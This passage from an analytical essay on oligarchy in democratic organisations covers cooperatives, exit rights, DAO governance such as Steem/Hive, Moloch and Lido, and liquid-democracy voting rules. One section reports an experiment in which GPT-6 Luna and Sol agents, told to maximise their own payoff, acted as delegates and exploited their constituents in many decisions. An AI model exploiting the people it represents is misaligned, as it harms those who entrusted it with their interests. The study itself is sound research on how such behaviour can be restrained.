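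No foreign subsidiary had converted by the time of the study, and the financial crisis pushed the subject aside. One corporate manager told the researchers that introducing the model abroad was "no longer on the agenda." According to Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025*, 9,708 of its 26,975 industrial workers were at plants outside Spain. If none of those plants has converted since, at least 36 percent of the industrial workforce has no vote.

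Members who have a vote can still use it on large questions. In November, Enpresa Bidea's *Onnera Groupek Fagor Taldea utziko du* (2026) reported that 70 percent of members at Onnera, a maker of catering equipment, had backed leaving the Fagor group of cooperatives. Mondragon therefore seems fairly democratic for its members but a conventional employer for everyone else, so a study that surveyed only members would miss most of the drift toward rule by a few.

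### How often cooperatives recover

Case studies published between 1980 and 2020 cover 74 democratic enterprises outside Mondragon. Thirty-nine showed no sign of degeneration, eight had degenerated and recovered, twenty showed some tendency to degenerate, and seven had degenerated fully. These results are hard to reconcile with an iron law of oligarchy. But the risk of full degeneration may be higher than seven in 74, because researchers tend to study cooperatives that work, and a firm that closed early leaves nobody to interview. Researchers also observed eight of the 39 healthy firms at only one point in time, so they can't rule out an earlier decline in those firms.

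Whether Mondragon counts as degenerated also depends on whether one assesses its parts or the whole. The same research treats a firm as fully degenerated in the constitutional sense when fewer than a third of its staff are members. None of the nine Mondragon enterprises or groups examined met that definition, but Mondragon as a whole did by 2007.

A cooperative can grow without diluting its membership. Consum, a Spanish supermarket cooperative, employed 23,031 people in 2025, and 93.8 percent of them were worker-members, according to Diari València's *Consum Closes 2025 with 9.7% Revenue Increase and 122 Million Profit*. One reason may be that Consum grew by opening shops in Spain, where new staff can join under the same law, while Mondragon grew by buying factories abroad. The membership figure rules out constitutional degeneration, but we cannot tell from it who makes Consum's decisions.

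Workers at a hotel in Buenos Aires occupied it after it went bankrupt and ran it as a cooperative with equal pay for everyone. Christiaens (2022), in *Worker Co-Operatives for the 21st Century*, reviews the sociologist Denise Kasparian's study of the hotel. Power became more concentrated as the founding members used their reputation to gain positions of authority, and they set up bonuses that favoured themselves. But they were not entrenched, and when some of them mismanaged the business or embezzled money, the other members expelled them.

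Garcia and McLachlan's *Worker cooperative 'regeneration'* (2025) reports that members of cooperatives in Brazil's Landless Rural Workers Movement have kept direct control over decisions. These cooperatives emphasise equal rights, shared work and regular self-criticism as well as voting. The researchers worked alongside the members and relied partly on the members' own opinions of how well these measures worked, so the study may overstate their success. The movement also gives the cooperatives a political purpose beyond selling their produce, which an ordinary firm may find hard to imitate.

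### A law, a tendency or a threat

One critic of Michels, Darcy Leach, argues in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005) that researchers have never settled what counts as oligarchy. Some look only at the formal structure and miss an elite that operates outside it. Others treat an organisation's growing caution as the sign of oligarchy, and so can't account for a radical group controlled by a clique. Leach proposes that oligarchy exists when an entrenched minority holds illegitimate power, whether formal or informal.

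A drawback of this definition is that someone has to decide what is legitimate. Members of Michels's German party accepted their executive, so his best example might not meet it, even though the executive helped shape their opinion through its control of the party press. For most purposes, it seems easier to test for entrenchment and treat members' approval as separate evidence.

*Breaking the iron law of oligarchy* (Voss and Sherman, 2000) contests the claim that an organisation can't recover its original purpose. Voss and Sherman studied local unions in northern California, some of which had gone back to recruiting new workers and organising protests after years of mainly serving existing members. In the locals that changed most, a political crisis had brought in new leaders, some leaders had been activists outside the labour movement, and the national union pushed for change.

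This is good evidence that unions don't have to stay cautious, but weaker evidence that they can avoid rule by a few, because some of the pressure came from above. When a national office replaces a passive local leadership, the union can become more radical without its leaders becoming easier to remove. In a later brief on the same research, the Scholars Strategy Network (2013) concludes that the shift is difficult but possible.

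Thomas Diefenbach's 2019 article in *Organization Studies* disputes the logic of Michels's iron law of oligarchy. Lassila, Kimppa and colleagues (2020), who discussed the article at a seminar in Turku, list the six steps he finds in Michels's argument, which run from the division of labour through specialist leaders to a closed caste that no one can control. Diefenbach disputes each step. An organisation can need specialists, for instance, and still let members dismiss them. He also objects that no evidence could refute the law, because a democratic organisation might always become an oligarchy later. The Turku group thinks that he ends up turning the iron law into an "iron threat", and that he pays too little attention to people who seek power and keep it.

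Defenders of the law can reply that the exceptions are few, small or temporary. Exceptions look less rare now than when the ITU stood nearly alone, because there are dozens of case studies of cooperatives. Small size does seem to help, and the Turku group agrees that larger organisations are more prone to oligarchy. *Unlearning for democratic organizing* (Powell and Bartels, 2026) describes four British worker cooperatives that have organised democratically for more than twenty years, but its threshold for a large cooperative was only 50 members. The ITU was far larger, so size does not rule democracy out.

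The hardest objection to answer is that these organisations are only temporarily democratic, because a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose 2 percent of democratic organisations become oligarchies each year and none recovers. After 50 years, 64 percent will have become oligarchies, and eventually nearly all will. On those assumptions, Michels is right in the long run, even though few organisations drift in any given year.

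Recovery keeps the share of oligarchies from rising to 100 percent. If 2 percent of democratic organisations become oligarchies each year and 4 percent of oligarchies become democratic again, the share of oligarchies settles at a third. With a yearly rate of drift d and a yearly rate of recovery r, the long-run share is d/(d + r). These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But because the long-run share depends on recovery as well as drift, the auto workers and the Tafalla plant matter more to the argument than another cooperative that hasn't drifted yet. The formula also gives the law's defenders a claim that evidence could count against, since most organisations would be democratic in the long run if the recovery rate were well above the rate of drift.

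### What the exceptions have in common

Several conditions recur in these cases, and a founder can write some of them into the rules.

| Condition | Where it appeared | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Organised opposition | ITU parties, auto workers' reform caucus | Allow factions and give them the member list and space in official publications |
| Units with their own officers and funds | ITU locals | Create them at the start, before there is a centre that would have to give up power |
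| A soft landing after defeat | ITU officers | Tie officers' pay to members' pay and keep their old jobs open |
| Contact among members outside official channels | Printers' clubs | Fund a forum that the operators don't moderate |
| Votes for most of those who do the work | Consum, Tafalla | Set a deadline for admitting staff, and apply it to subsidiaries |
| Pressure from outside | Auto workers' settlement, Californian locals | Give members rights that a court will enforce |
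| Small size | British cooperatives | Divide a large organisation into smaller ones |

Pay and admission rules are the easiest to adopt, although members who profit from keeping a cooperative closed may later vote to repeal them. The rules also have to cover everyone the organisation employs, or the operators can expand through subsidiaries, as Mondragon did. Splitting up is less attractive when a firm must be large to compete, which is why Mondragon grew.

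Organised opposition probably does the most to keep leaders removable, because it gives someone a personal reason to watch them and a practical way to replace them. In *Plebeian cooperativism*, Christiaens reaches a similar view about cooperatives and calls for permanent institutions through which ordinary workers can contest their managers' decisions. Such institutions would protect existing opponents, but they can't guarantee that anyone will come forward. The competing parties in the International Typographical Union (ITU) grew out of secret societies that printers had formed for other reasons.

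## When does the threat of leaving keep delegates honest?

The printers' opposition party let members change their union from the inside. Members who dislike how their organisation works can also leave it. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman used *voice* to mean complaining, voting and campaigning, and *exit* to mean leaving. Exit can mean withdrawing a delegation or quitting the organisation with one's share of its resources.

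Exit avoids part of the problem that stopped the club members from paying for an inquiry. A constituent who notices a theft can leave without persuading anyone, whereas dismissing the delegate takes a majority, most of whom have to learn what the delegate did. Hirschman conceded in a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, that he had underrated voice and had assumed that only the loyal lose anything by leaving. Constituents often give up a lot when they leave. The threat of leaving also deters only delegates who would lose something if constituents left.

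### Somewhere to go

A constituent who leaves needs somewhere else to go. Reformers in American cities wanted to merge the jumble of towns, counties and special districts into one big government. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) thought the jumble might work better than it looked. They called it *polycentric*, meaning it had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent of one another. Residents could compare towns and move to the one whose services and taxes suited them.

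A town could also change suppliers without its residents moving. When Lakewood, California, became a city in 1954, it bought its public services from Los Angeles County, and other new cities copied the arrangement. The county sold policing by the patrol car, with support services included in the price. A city that disliked the offer could do the work itself or, for some services, hire a private firm or a neighbouring city. Ostrom and colleagues report that the county changed how it ran its police, fire and library services to become more efficient and responsive. They didn't compare it with a county whose customers couldn't leave, so this only suggests that exit made the difference.

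Competition fails when one centre owns something the others can't do without. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct and forced neighbouring areas to join the city if they wanted the new water. Aligica and Tarko's *Polycentricity* includes an overarching set of rules in its definition of the term. The aqueduct is a good argument for doing so, because independent centres don't protect anybody for long if the strongest can absorb the rest.

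### Why exit protects small groups better than large ones

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model how much a delegate loses when a constituent leaves. People can act alone or join a group run by a self-interested delegate. Time passes in rounds, and the model uses these symbols:

- m is the number of people in the group, including the delegate.
- κ is the fixed cost of running a group for one round, which its members share equally.
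- ℓ is what each constituent loses per round by giving up control.
- d is what the delegate takes from one exploited constituent per round.
- L is the number of rounds for which a delegation is binding.
- δ is the probability, after each round, that there will be another.
- α is the probability that an exploited constituent notices and leaves at the next opportunity.

Someone who acts alone gives up κ per round. A constituent gives up κ/m and also loses ℓ, so joining an honest delegate is worthwhile if κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ, or m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ). The benefit grows with the size of the group, so people want to join large ones.

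The delegate cares about how much a departure raises its own share of the cost. When one constituent leaves a group of m, that share rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)). With κ = 1, a departure raises the delegate's cost by 0.17 per round in a group of three and by about 0.001 in a group of 30.

Suppose the delegate exploits one constituent throughout a lock-in period. The expected gain is

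d(1 + δ + … + δᴸ⁻¹) = d(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ)

The constituent then leaves with probability α, and nobody takes the empty place. The delegate pays the higher share in every later round, for an expected loss of

αδᴸκ/(m(m − 1)(1 − δ))

A selfish delegate refrains from exploitation when the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ/(d(1 − δᴸ))

When κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1, nobody should join a group of two, because the constituent saves 0.5 and loses 0.6. In a group of three, the saving rises to 0.67, so three is the minimum. A delegate gains 1.96 by exploiting one constituent for a period. This is less than the expected loss in a group of seven (2.26) but more than the expected loss in a group of eight (1.70), so seven is the maximum. A population of 30 therefore needs between five and ten delegates for everyone to belong to a group of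 three to seven.

| Change from the example | Largest group that exit protects | Delegates needed for 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 to 10 |
| Lock-in of 1 round instead of 5 | 16 | 2 to 10 |
| Lock-in of 20 rounds | 3 | 10 |
| Half the chance of detection and departure | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Twice the gain from exploitation | 5 | 6 to 10 |

A long lock-in is very harmful because the delegate collects for longer before anyone can leave. With a lock-in of 20 rounds, every group must have exactly three members, and a population of 31 cannot be divided into groups of three.

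Improving the other terms raises the maximum size only slowly, because it grows with roughly the square root of the right-hand side. Suppose 1,000 people shared the same fixed cost of 1. The threat of exit would deter their delegate only if exploiting a constituent brought in less than 0.00002 per round, or about 2 percent of each member's fee. In a large organisation, then, the threat that one member might leave does almost nothing to deter the delegate.

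An oversized group endangers some members more than others. With the numbers in the example and a group of 30, the delegate does best to exploit 23 constituents and treat the other six well. Each departure makes the remaining constituents more valuable to the delegate. When only the delegate and six constituents are left, the delegate would lose more from another departure than it would gain by exploiting that constituent. The six would have no complaint and might honestly vouch for the delegate.

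The result changes if members leave together. Suppose all 29 constituents would quit if the delegate exploited even one of them. The delegate would then bear the whole cost alone, an expected loss of about 92, while exploiting all 29 for a period would bring in only 57. With these numbers, the threat of collective exit would protect groups of up to 48. But the threat requires unharmed members to give up a good arrangement for the sake of those who were harmed, and each would prefer to let the others leave.

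Experiments with Chilean fishers, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite, fit the model's treatment of detection. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often formed a single group. Without monitoring, they formed more groups, which were much smaller. This support is only indirect, because the fishers may have worried more about cheating by one another than by a leader.

### Thirty AI agents choose their delegates

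Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had AI agents play the game with the numbers in the example. In each of ten runs, GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, controlled 30 agents for 20 periods of five rounds. Five runs were centralised at the start, with one randomly chosen delegate in charge of everyone. In the other five, all the agents began as independents and could volunteer to become delegates. The researchers paired each run of the first kind with one of the second and used the same random draws for both.

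At the end of each period, every exploited constituent had to leave, while the others could stay or go. Agents without a group could volunteer to lead a new one, join someone else's or act alone. Constituents couldn't vote a delegate out, although AI agents can in some other experiments, so leaving was their only defence.

Several delegates often held power at once. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven members, and this happened at some point in every run. But the arrangement kept breaking down. Agents joined large groups for the lower fees, their delegates exploited them, they left, and new groups formed. Some groups reached 14 members, twice the maximum size at which the threat of leaving could protect members from exploitation.

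A group of the right size did not guarantee honest treatment either. After the opening period, delegates exploited constituents 52.9 percent of the time in the runs with a centralised start and 42.2 percent in the others.

Delegates captured 91.9 percent of the groups' gains over acting alone after a decentralised start, and 104.4 percent after a centralised one. The second figure exceeds 100 because constituents lost 4.4 for every 100 that sharing costs saved. Constituents as a whole did worse than if they had stayed alone in four of the five runs with a centralised start, and in none of the five with a decentralised start. Five pairs of runs are too few for a precise estimate, but it seems that starting with everyone under one delegate hurt constituents in a way that later exits didn't undo.

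Each agent was instructed to maximise its own payoff, and exploitation was called "alternative treatment". The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how greedy these models are by default, but better evidence about how well exit restrains an agent trying to be selfish.

### Why replaceable members have little leverage

To see whether a larger model would behave differently, the researchers gave GPT-6 Sol the same situations that Luna's agents had faced, without telling it what Luna had chosen. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.53 percent of cases and Sol in 99.17 percent, but they differed more in how they used the position.

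| Situations in which the model began to exploit someone new | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,988 decisions | 31.79% | 41.80% |
| Groups of three to seven | 20.76% | 31.46% |
| Groups of more than seven | 28.00% | 44.00% |

Luna exploited most often in groups of two, which fall outside both ranges of sizes, so its overall rate is higher than its rate in either range. A constituent in a group of two would be better off alone and had reason to leave even without being exploited, so the delegate had little to lose by exploiting them.

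Both models exploited more in groups above seven than in groups of three to seven, as the formula predicts. But under the formula's assumptions, a selfish delegate would never exploit anyone in the smaller groups. The assumption that places stay empty after constituents leave probably failed, because in the simulations new constituents could join and those who had left could become eligible to return.

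The models' written explanations suggest the same cause, though Mukhopadhyay and colleagues caution that such explanations do not establish what caused the choices. In 440 situations, Sol chose to exploit and Luna did not. The researchers sorted the wording of the explanations into four themes and measured how much weight each model gave them. Luna gave 67.3 percent of the weight to the higher fees it would pay after losing members, while Sol gave this 3.3 percent. Sol gave 64.5 percent to turnover and the members it would still have, while Luna gave this 15.0 percent.

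If Sol did reason this way, it had some justification. If someone fills each vacancy after one period, the expected loss from a departure in a group of seven falls from 2.26 to 0.11, while the gain from exploitation stays at 1.96. The threat of leaving would then protect only groups of two, which nobody has reason to join. A group of seven would be safe only if the vacancy lasted 200 rounds, and the simulations lasted only 100. Luna may have held back because it treated departures as more permanent than they were.

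Delegates could easily replace constituents who left, partly because no agent could find out how a delegate had treated anyone else. A newcomer couldn't tell an honest delegate from one who had just driven out half a group. A public record of exploitation would make constituents harder to replace, and might help them more than having another place to go.

### Steem and Hive

Constituents of a blockchain called Steem tried to leave together in 2020. Steem runs a social media site called Steemit, and its token holders elect 20 *witnesses*, the delegates who control its rules. That February, Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called TRON, acquired 30 percent of the tokens, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs. The stake's original owner had created much of it before the public launch. Community members said it had always been meant for attracting new users, and the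 witnesses froze it.

On 2 March, Steemit and TRON replaced the witnesses with 20 of their own. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that three exchanges, Huobi, Binance and Poloniex, supplied votes. Community members accused the exchanges of voting with their customers' deposits. In The Block's *Tron takeover?*, Binance's head, Changpeng Zhao, denies taking money and says he thought it was a regular upgrade. Huobi and Binance withdrew their votes, but by then the opposing sides no longer trusted each other.

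The critics left later that month. They copied the blockchain, including its accounts and balances, and restarted it as Hive, but left out the disputed stake. They announced that Hive would include accounts that had "showcased these same values and shared goals." They had left in protest at the community being shut out, but they also decided who belonged to it. They added a rule that newly staked tokens could not vote for 30 days, which makes it harder for an exchange to swing a vote quickly with deposits.

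People who left Steem kept their old posts and their Steem tokens, and they received a matching balance in the new token. Nearly everyone they knew also had an account on the new chain. The leavers couldn't take the Steemit name and website, or the users who preferred to stay.

Their old tokens were also at risk. In May, two months after the split, Steem's new leadership changed the software again and confiscated $6.3 million from users. *SteemOps* (2021) explains that staked tokens leave Steem in thirteen equal weekly portions. Someone who began withdrawing on the day Hive launched would still have had five portions on Steem when the confiscation happened. A legal letter from those affected, quoted by Cryptonewz (2020), calls the change a "planned theft", while Steemit accused witnesses who had helped Hive of betraying the token holders.

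Most people who leave a social network can't take a copy of it with them. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) followed users who moved from Twitter to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, after Elon Musk bought Twitter. On average, only 5.99 percent of the accounts a user had followed on Twitter moved too. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) describes scholars who tried the same move. Their strong professional ties and shared purpose should have helped them leave together, but many returned to Twitter, where their colleagues still were.

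Copying also fails when an organisation holds assets, as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues in his essay *Moving beyond coin voting governance*. If an attacker takes over the governance of a blockchain, users can copy the chain without losing anything, though coordinating the move takes considerable effort. Users of MakerDAO, which issues a stablecoin backed by deposits, could copy its software just as easily, but the attacker would keep the ether and other deposits.

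### Leaving with a share of the treasury

Some DAOs solve that problem by letting members withdraw assets when they leave. Gitcoin's *MolochDAO* describes the best-known design. Members pay into a shared treasury in return for voting shares. After a proposal passes, it takes effect only after a waiting period. During that time, members who dislike the decision can *ragequit*, destroying their shares and receiving a proportional part of the treasury.

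Suppose ten members have equal shares in a treasury of 1,000, and the DAO approves a payment of 500 to a company that three of them own. Without a right to leave, each of the other seven loses 50. If four of those seven ragequit before the payment is made, each takes out 100. The treasury then holds 600, and the payment reduces it to 100. The other three non-owners are left with about 17 each, a loss of 83.

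The threat of leaving works under the Moloch rules mainly because of the waiting period. In the delegation model, a constituent suffers for L rounds and then leaves. The waiting period lets an attentive member leave before losing anything, and the delegate then has less to take from those who remain. But the loss falls on members who weren't watching. If the three bystanders in the example had been too busy to read proposals, their colleagues' exit would have left them worse off.

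In *Baal*, the third version of the Moloch software, members who voted yes on a proposal can quit only after the DAO has processed it, which prevents them from voting for an expense and then leaving others to pay it. Members who leave can also claim only the tokens on an approved list. They lose their votes, any claim to the treasury's other assets, and whatever benefit they expected from projects the DAO has already paid for.

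The right to leave doesn't fully protect members from one another. A 2020 audit of a related organisation, Consensys' *The LAO*, notes that members could also vote to expel someone, so a majority could remove a critic who wanted to stay. Leaving as a group is also harder than leaving alone. *Moloch V2 to V3 upgrade Patterns* considers having all members ragequit and put their money into a new DAO. Members would control their own funds throughout, but according to the note, the move would take a great deal of coordination and some members might not complete it.

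### Lido's delayed decisions

In a Moloch-style DAO, the voters own the money. At Lido, users deposit ether, which Lido stakes for them, and receive a token called stETH in return, but holders of another token, LDO, make the decisions. In Lido's *LDO+stETH dual governance*, a developer describes this as a principal–agent problem, in which the people who decide may have different interests from the people whose money is at stake.

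LDO holders have since voted to give the depositors a way to resist. Normally, a decision takes effect after a wait of three days. stETH holders who object can lock their tokens in a special account. Lido's *Dual Governance* gives two thresholds:

- If they lock 1 percent of all stETH, decisions wait for between 5 and 45 days, depending on how many more tokens join the protest.
- If they lock 10 percent, no decision can take effect until the protesters have withdrawn their ether.

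The protesters can't replace the LDO holders or make proposals, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*. But if the DAO cancels the disputed decision during the wait, the protesters can unlock their tokens and stay.

Those who leave get their ether back but have no claim on Lido's treasury. They may also have to wait, because Ethereum limits how quickly stake can leave. According to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*, people who had already requested a withdrawal and then added their withdrawal claim to the protest face a further delay of 60 to 180 days if the protest reaches 10 percent. Those who want to be sure of getting out early therefore do better to withdraw without joining the protest, which leaves it to others.

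In the delegation model, each additional constituent is worth less than the last, but this need not be true at Lido. Lido keeps a share of the staking rewards, so losing a tenth of the deposits costs it about a tenth of that income, however large it has become. But the temptation to act against depositors also grows with size, since one harmful decision could affect every deposit. The thresholds turn many small exits into one large event that LDO holders can't ignore, much like the collective exit that would protect a group of 48. Depositors who together hold less than 1 percent can't delay anything and can only leave.

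### Who leaves, and who stays behind

Exit is most useful to people who can leave easily. Someone with a job and a mortgage in one town has little practical choice among local governments, however the boundaries are drawn. A member on holiday misses the chance to ragequit and pays for a decision that a trader who follows the forum every day can escape. If a delegate can tell who is stuck, the sensible strategy is to treat those who can leave well and exploit the rest, as in the group of 30 where six constituents had nothing to complain about.

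Leaving can also make the organisation worse for those who remain. Hirschman's example is a public school in decline. The parents who care most about quality would have fought hardest to improve the school, but they are often the first to pay for a private one.

Voluntary departures can protect an incumbent just as expulsions can. In the association where 60 of 100 members wanted a new board, the board would survive if its 25 most determined opponents gave up and left, because its 40 supporters would outnumber the remaining 35. Similarly, when the contractors who opposed Aave Labs left, Labs offered to take over their work. Steem's new witnesses also faced fewer opponents on their own chain after their critics moved to Hive.

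The deputies Michels described used the threat of resigning as leverage, and constituents can use the threat of leaving in the same way if they don't have to carry it out. Lido's design supports this better than a simple right to quit, because depositors can show how many of them are ready to leave while they still have a reason to stay. A Moloch member who ragequits, by contrast, has already given up the vote. A founder who adopts exit rights could therefore require a public notice period during which members who plan to leave can still vote, and can change their minds if the decision is changed.

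## Can voting rules stop votes from piling up on a few delegates?

Members who can't easily leave an organisation need another form of protection from a delegate who has collected too many votes. The organisation can try to protect them by changing how it assigns or counts delegated votes. Most rules for doing this are still proposals, supported by theorems and simulations but very few measurements from real organisations.

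### Caps on a delegate's weight

The simplest rule is a cap on the number of votes each delegate can hold. Under French law, a person attending a meeting of flat owners in a shared building may carry at most three proxies, unless all the votes they hold come to 10 percent or less. Theory also supports caps. Kahng and colleagues showed that limiting how many votes a delegate can hold usually stops delegation from making a large group's decisions worse.

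Jan Behrens and the other developers of LiquidFeedback, the software the German Pirate Party used, raised the standard objection to rules that limit how many votes a delegate can collect. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) reports their argument that members can always delegate outside the system by finding out how a delegate will vote and copying the ballot. The delegate then has the same power as before, but the records don't show it.

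Suppose an association caps delegates at 50 votes, and 300 members want to delegate to the same woman. The system accepts 49, since her own vote counts toward the cap. Of the other 251, perhaps 100 copy her ballot, 100 delegate to allies who always vote as she does, and 51 give up. She now controls 250 votes, though the register lists only 50 under her name.

The objection is sound, but it depends on constituents making an effort. A delegation stays in force without further action, whereas copying a delegate's ballot takes a few minutes at every vote. Many people delegate to avoid that work, so a cap probably takes away a delegate's least attentive constituents. Where ballots are public, researchers could study how many she loses by looking for members whose votes start to match hers once she reaches the cap, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

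### Choosing between two acceptable delegates

Gölz and colleagues wanted a rule that members would have no reason to evade. They proposed that each member may name several delegates she trusts, and an algorithm picks one of them for her so that the largest number of votes held by any delegate is as small as possible. Suppose 90 members trust Ana, 45 of them also trust Ben, and the other 45 also trust Cara. If each member names only Ana, she casts 91 votes, including her own. If each names both people they trust, the algorithm can assign 30 members to each delegate, so each delegate casts 31 votes.

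To see how much this would help in a large organisation, Gölz and colleagues modelled members who join one at a time. The first member votes directly. Each later member either delegates to someone who joined earlier, with probability d, or votes directly. In the simplest version, every earlier member is equally likely to be named.

Let S be the number of votes the first member holds when t people have joined. The next person adds to her total only if they delegate, and if the person they name is either her or someone whose vote already ends up with her. The chance of that is d × S/t, so on average

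S(t + 1) = (1 + d/t) × S(t)

and her expected total grows in proportion to tᵈ. As in the Pólya urn, early leaders therefore attract more of the later votes even though no member prefers them. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows, the heaviest delegate holds at least on the order of t^β votes, where β is a positive number that depends on d.

With two options per member, the heaviest delegate's total is log₂(log t) plus a bounded amount, where t is the number of members. If half the members delegate and membership rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the log₂(log t) term grows by about one vote, whereas the first member's expected total under the one-option rule becomes 100 times larger.

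Computer scientists call this effect *the power of two choices* and have long used it to share work among servers. If n balls each go into one of n bins at random, the fullest bin ends up with roughly log n/log log n balls. Picking two bins at random for each ball and using the emptier one reduces that to about log log n.

Naming two people instead of one helps because it squares a small probability. Suppose heavy delegates hold a tenth of all votes. A newcomer who names one person has a one in ten chance of adding to a heavy delegate's total. If the newcomer names two, that happens only when both names lead to heavy delegates, so the chance falls to one in a hundred. Far fewer delegates therefore reach the next level of weight. Squaring this smaller share gives the chance of reaching the level after that, roughly one in 10,000. After a few more levels, the share is too small to include even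 one delegate.

Finding the best assignment is harder when delegations form a tangled network. Gölz and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to a known one about flow through pipes. Each member pours in one unit of liquid, everyone who isn't voting sends all their liquid down a single pipe, and the task is to choose pipes so that the fullest outlet receives as little as possible. They can therefore use an existing algorithm, which guarantees that no delegate ends up with more than 1 + ln v times the lowest achievable maximum number of votes, where v is the number of people who vote directly. With 1,000 direct voters, that factor is about 8.

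They also prove that guaranteeing a factor of ½ log₂ v, or about 5 with 1,000 voters, is NP-hard, even if nobody names more than two people. Computer scientists know of no fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most think there is none. In *On Parameterized Complexity of Liquid Democracy*, Dey, Maiti and Sharma (2020) show that it is also NP-hard to decide whether any assignment keeps every delegate within a fixed cap, even when the cap is three votes or only three people vote directly.

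These results concern the worst cases, but the problem was much easier in simulations. Gölz and colleagues simulated groups of up to 5,000 members, using a simple rule that takes members in turn and gives each vote to whichever of the member's two chosen delegates has fewer votes. The rule ran very quickly and came close to the best possible assignment. Letting members name a third delegate helped little, and much of the benefit remained when only some of those delegating named two. But when the system picked between the two names at random, the top delegate held about as many votes as under ordinary delegation, so the benefit comes from balancing the votes, not just from having two names.

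In simulations, the rule failed when popularity attracted further nominations too strongly. Gölz and colleagues made a person's chance of being named proportional to (1 + nominations so far)^γ. The rule still worked well at γ = 1, where that chance rises linearly with nominations. At γ = 2 the advantage disappeared, because 99 percent of the members who delegated named the same person twice, nearly always the delegate who already had the most votes. Asking for a second name therefore helps little in an organisation whose members all want the same delegate.

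Requiring members to name two delegates wouldn't solve this. Members who want only the celebrity could add another very popular delegate who already has so many votes that the algorithm is unlikely to assign them more. Gölz and colleagues therefore keep the second name optional. They also recognise that whoever runs the algorithm could favour one side, so they propose assigning delegates before anyone votes and letting members who dislike their assignment vote directly.

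These results depend on an invented model of how people choose delegates. The researchers asked for the Pirate Party's data, but its privacy officer could not share it. It remains unknown how many members of a real organisation trust a second person enough to name them as a possible delegate.

### Votes that lose weight at each step

Liquid democracy lets delegates pass on the votes they receive, so a vote can end up with someone its owner has never heard of. Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues proposed in *Viscous Democracy for Social Networks* (2011) that a vote should lose a fixed fraction of its weight at each step. They argued that many online ties are weak, and that even a member who fully trusts a delegate may not trust that person's delegate. They called the system *viscous* because votes flow less freely through it.

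If a vote keeps a fraction α of its weight at each step, one that has travelled k steps counts for αᵏ. With α = 0.5, the person at the end of a chain of ten delegators has

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024 ≈ 2 votes

instead of 11. But someone with ten direct constituents has 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. Damping therefore limits long chains much more than it limits popularity. Even with α = 0.1, a delegate with 1,000 direct constituents would have 101 votes.

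This matters because delegates in DAOs rarely pass votes on to other delegates. *Fairness in Token Delegation* mapped the delegations in five DAOs and found star-shaped networks, in which many accounts delegate directly to a few well-known names. In the largest, ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, 6,614 accounts had delegated to the same delegate.

Damping weakens a popular delegate relative to people who vote for themselves. If she has 50 direct constituents and 50 other members vote directly, she has 51 of 101 votes, a majority. With α = 0.5, each constituent's vote counts for half, so she has 26 of 76, or 34 percent. But this gives her constituents half as much say as everyone else, and people often delegate because they have less free time. Under token voting, damping can also help the largest owner. An owner who votes 30 tokens directly keeps 30 votes, while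 a delegate to whom small holders have entrusted 50 tokens drops to 25.

Members can recover the weight their votes lose along a chain without breaking any rule. They can recover some of it by delegating directly to the person at the end of the chain, or all of it by copying her ballot by hand. The choice of α can also change who has the highest score. In an example from Boldi and colleagues, the member with the most direct supporters scores highest when α is 0.2, but another member, who gains more from indirect support, scores highest when α is 0.9. An operator who can change α after seeing the delegations could therefore choose which of them ranks first.

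Damping may also improve decisions. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2024) gives an example with three people who vote directly. The first is right 90 percent of the time and sits at the end of a chain of four delegators. The other two are right 80 percent of the time and have one delegator each. Without damping, the first has five votes against four and decides alone, so the group is right 90 percent of the time. With α below about 0.85, any two of the three can outvote the third, and the group is right 92.8 percent of the time.

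If the other two were right only 40 percent of the time, the same damping would cut the group's accuracy from 90 to about 59 percent. (Armstrong and colleagues print 77 percent, which doesn't match the probability that at least two of the three are right.) In their simulations, mostly of 100 voters, damping often helped, by as much as 10 to 20 percent, when the average voter was right more than half the time, but usually did not help when the average voter was right less than half the time. They accept that damping departs from "one person, one vote" and may be unsuitable where equality is essential.

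*Liquid FM* (2015), a music recommendation system, is the only working use of damped delegation that is easy to find. No political party or DAO seems to have tried the method on an important decision.

### Delegations that members can suspend

LiquidFeedback limits long chains with a milder mechanism. Members set a standing delegation, which the system suspends on any issue they vote on themselves. A delegated vote therefore stops at the first person in the chain who votes directly.

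*Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a measure of power. In its model, each member leaves an issue to their delegate with probability p and votes directly otherwise. A vote k steps away then reaches a given delegate with probability pᵏ, and the delegate's power is the number of votes she can expect to cast if she takes part. The formula is the same as for damping, with p in place of α, but here every vote cast counts in full and the only uncertainty is who casts it.

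| Votes held by the final delegate | Chain of ten delegators | Ten direct constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary count | 11 | 11 |
| Damping with α = 0.5 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Expected, if members vote directly half the time | 2.0 | 6 |
| Expected, if members vote directly once in 100 times | 10.5 | 10.9 |

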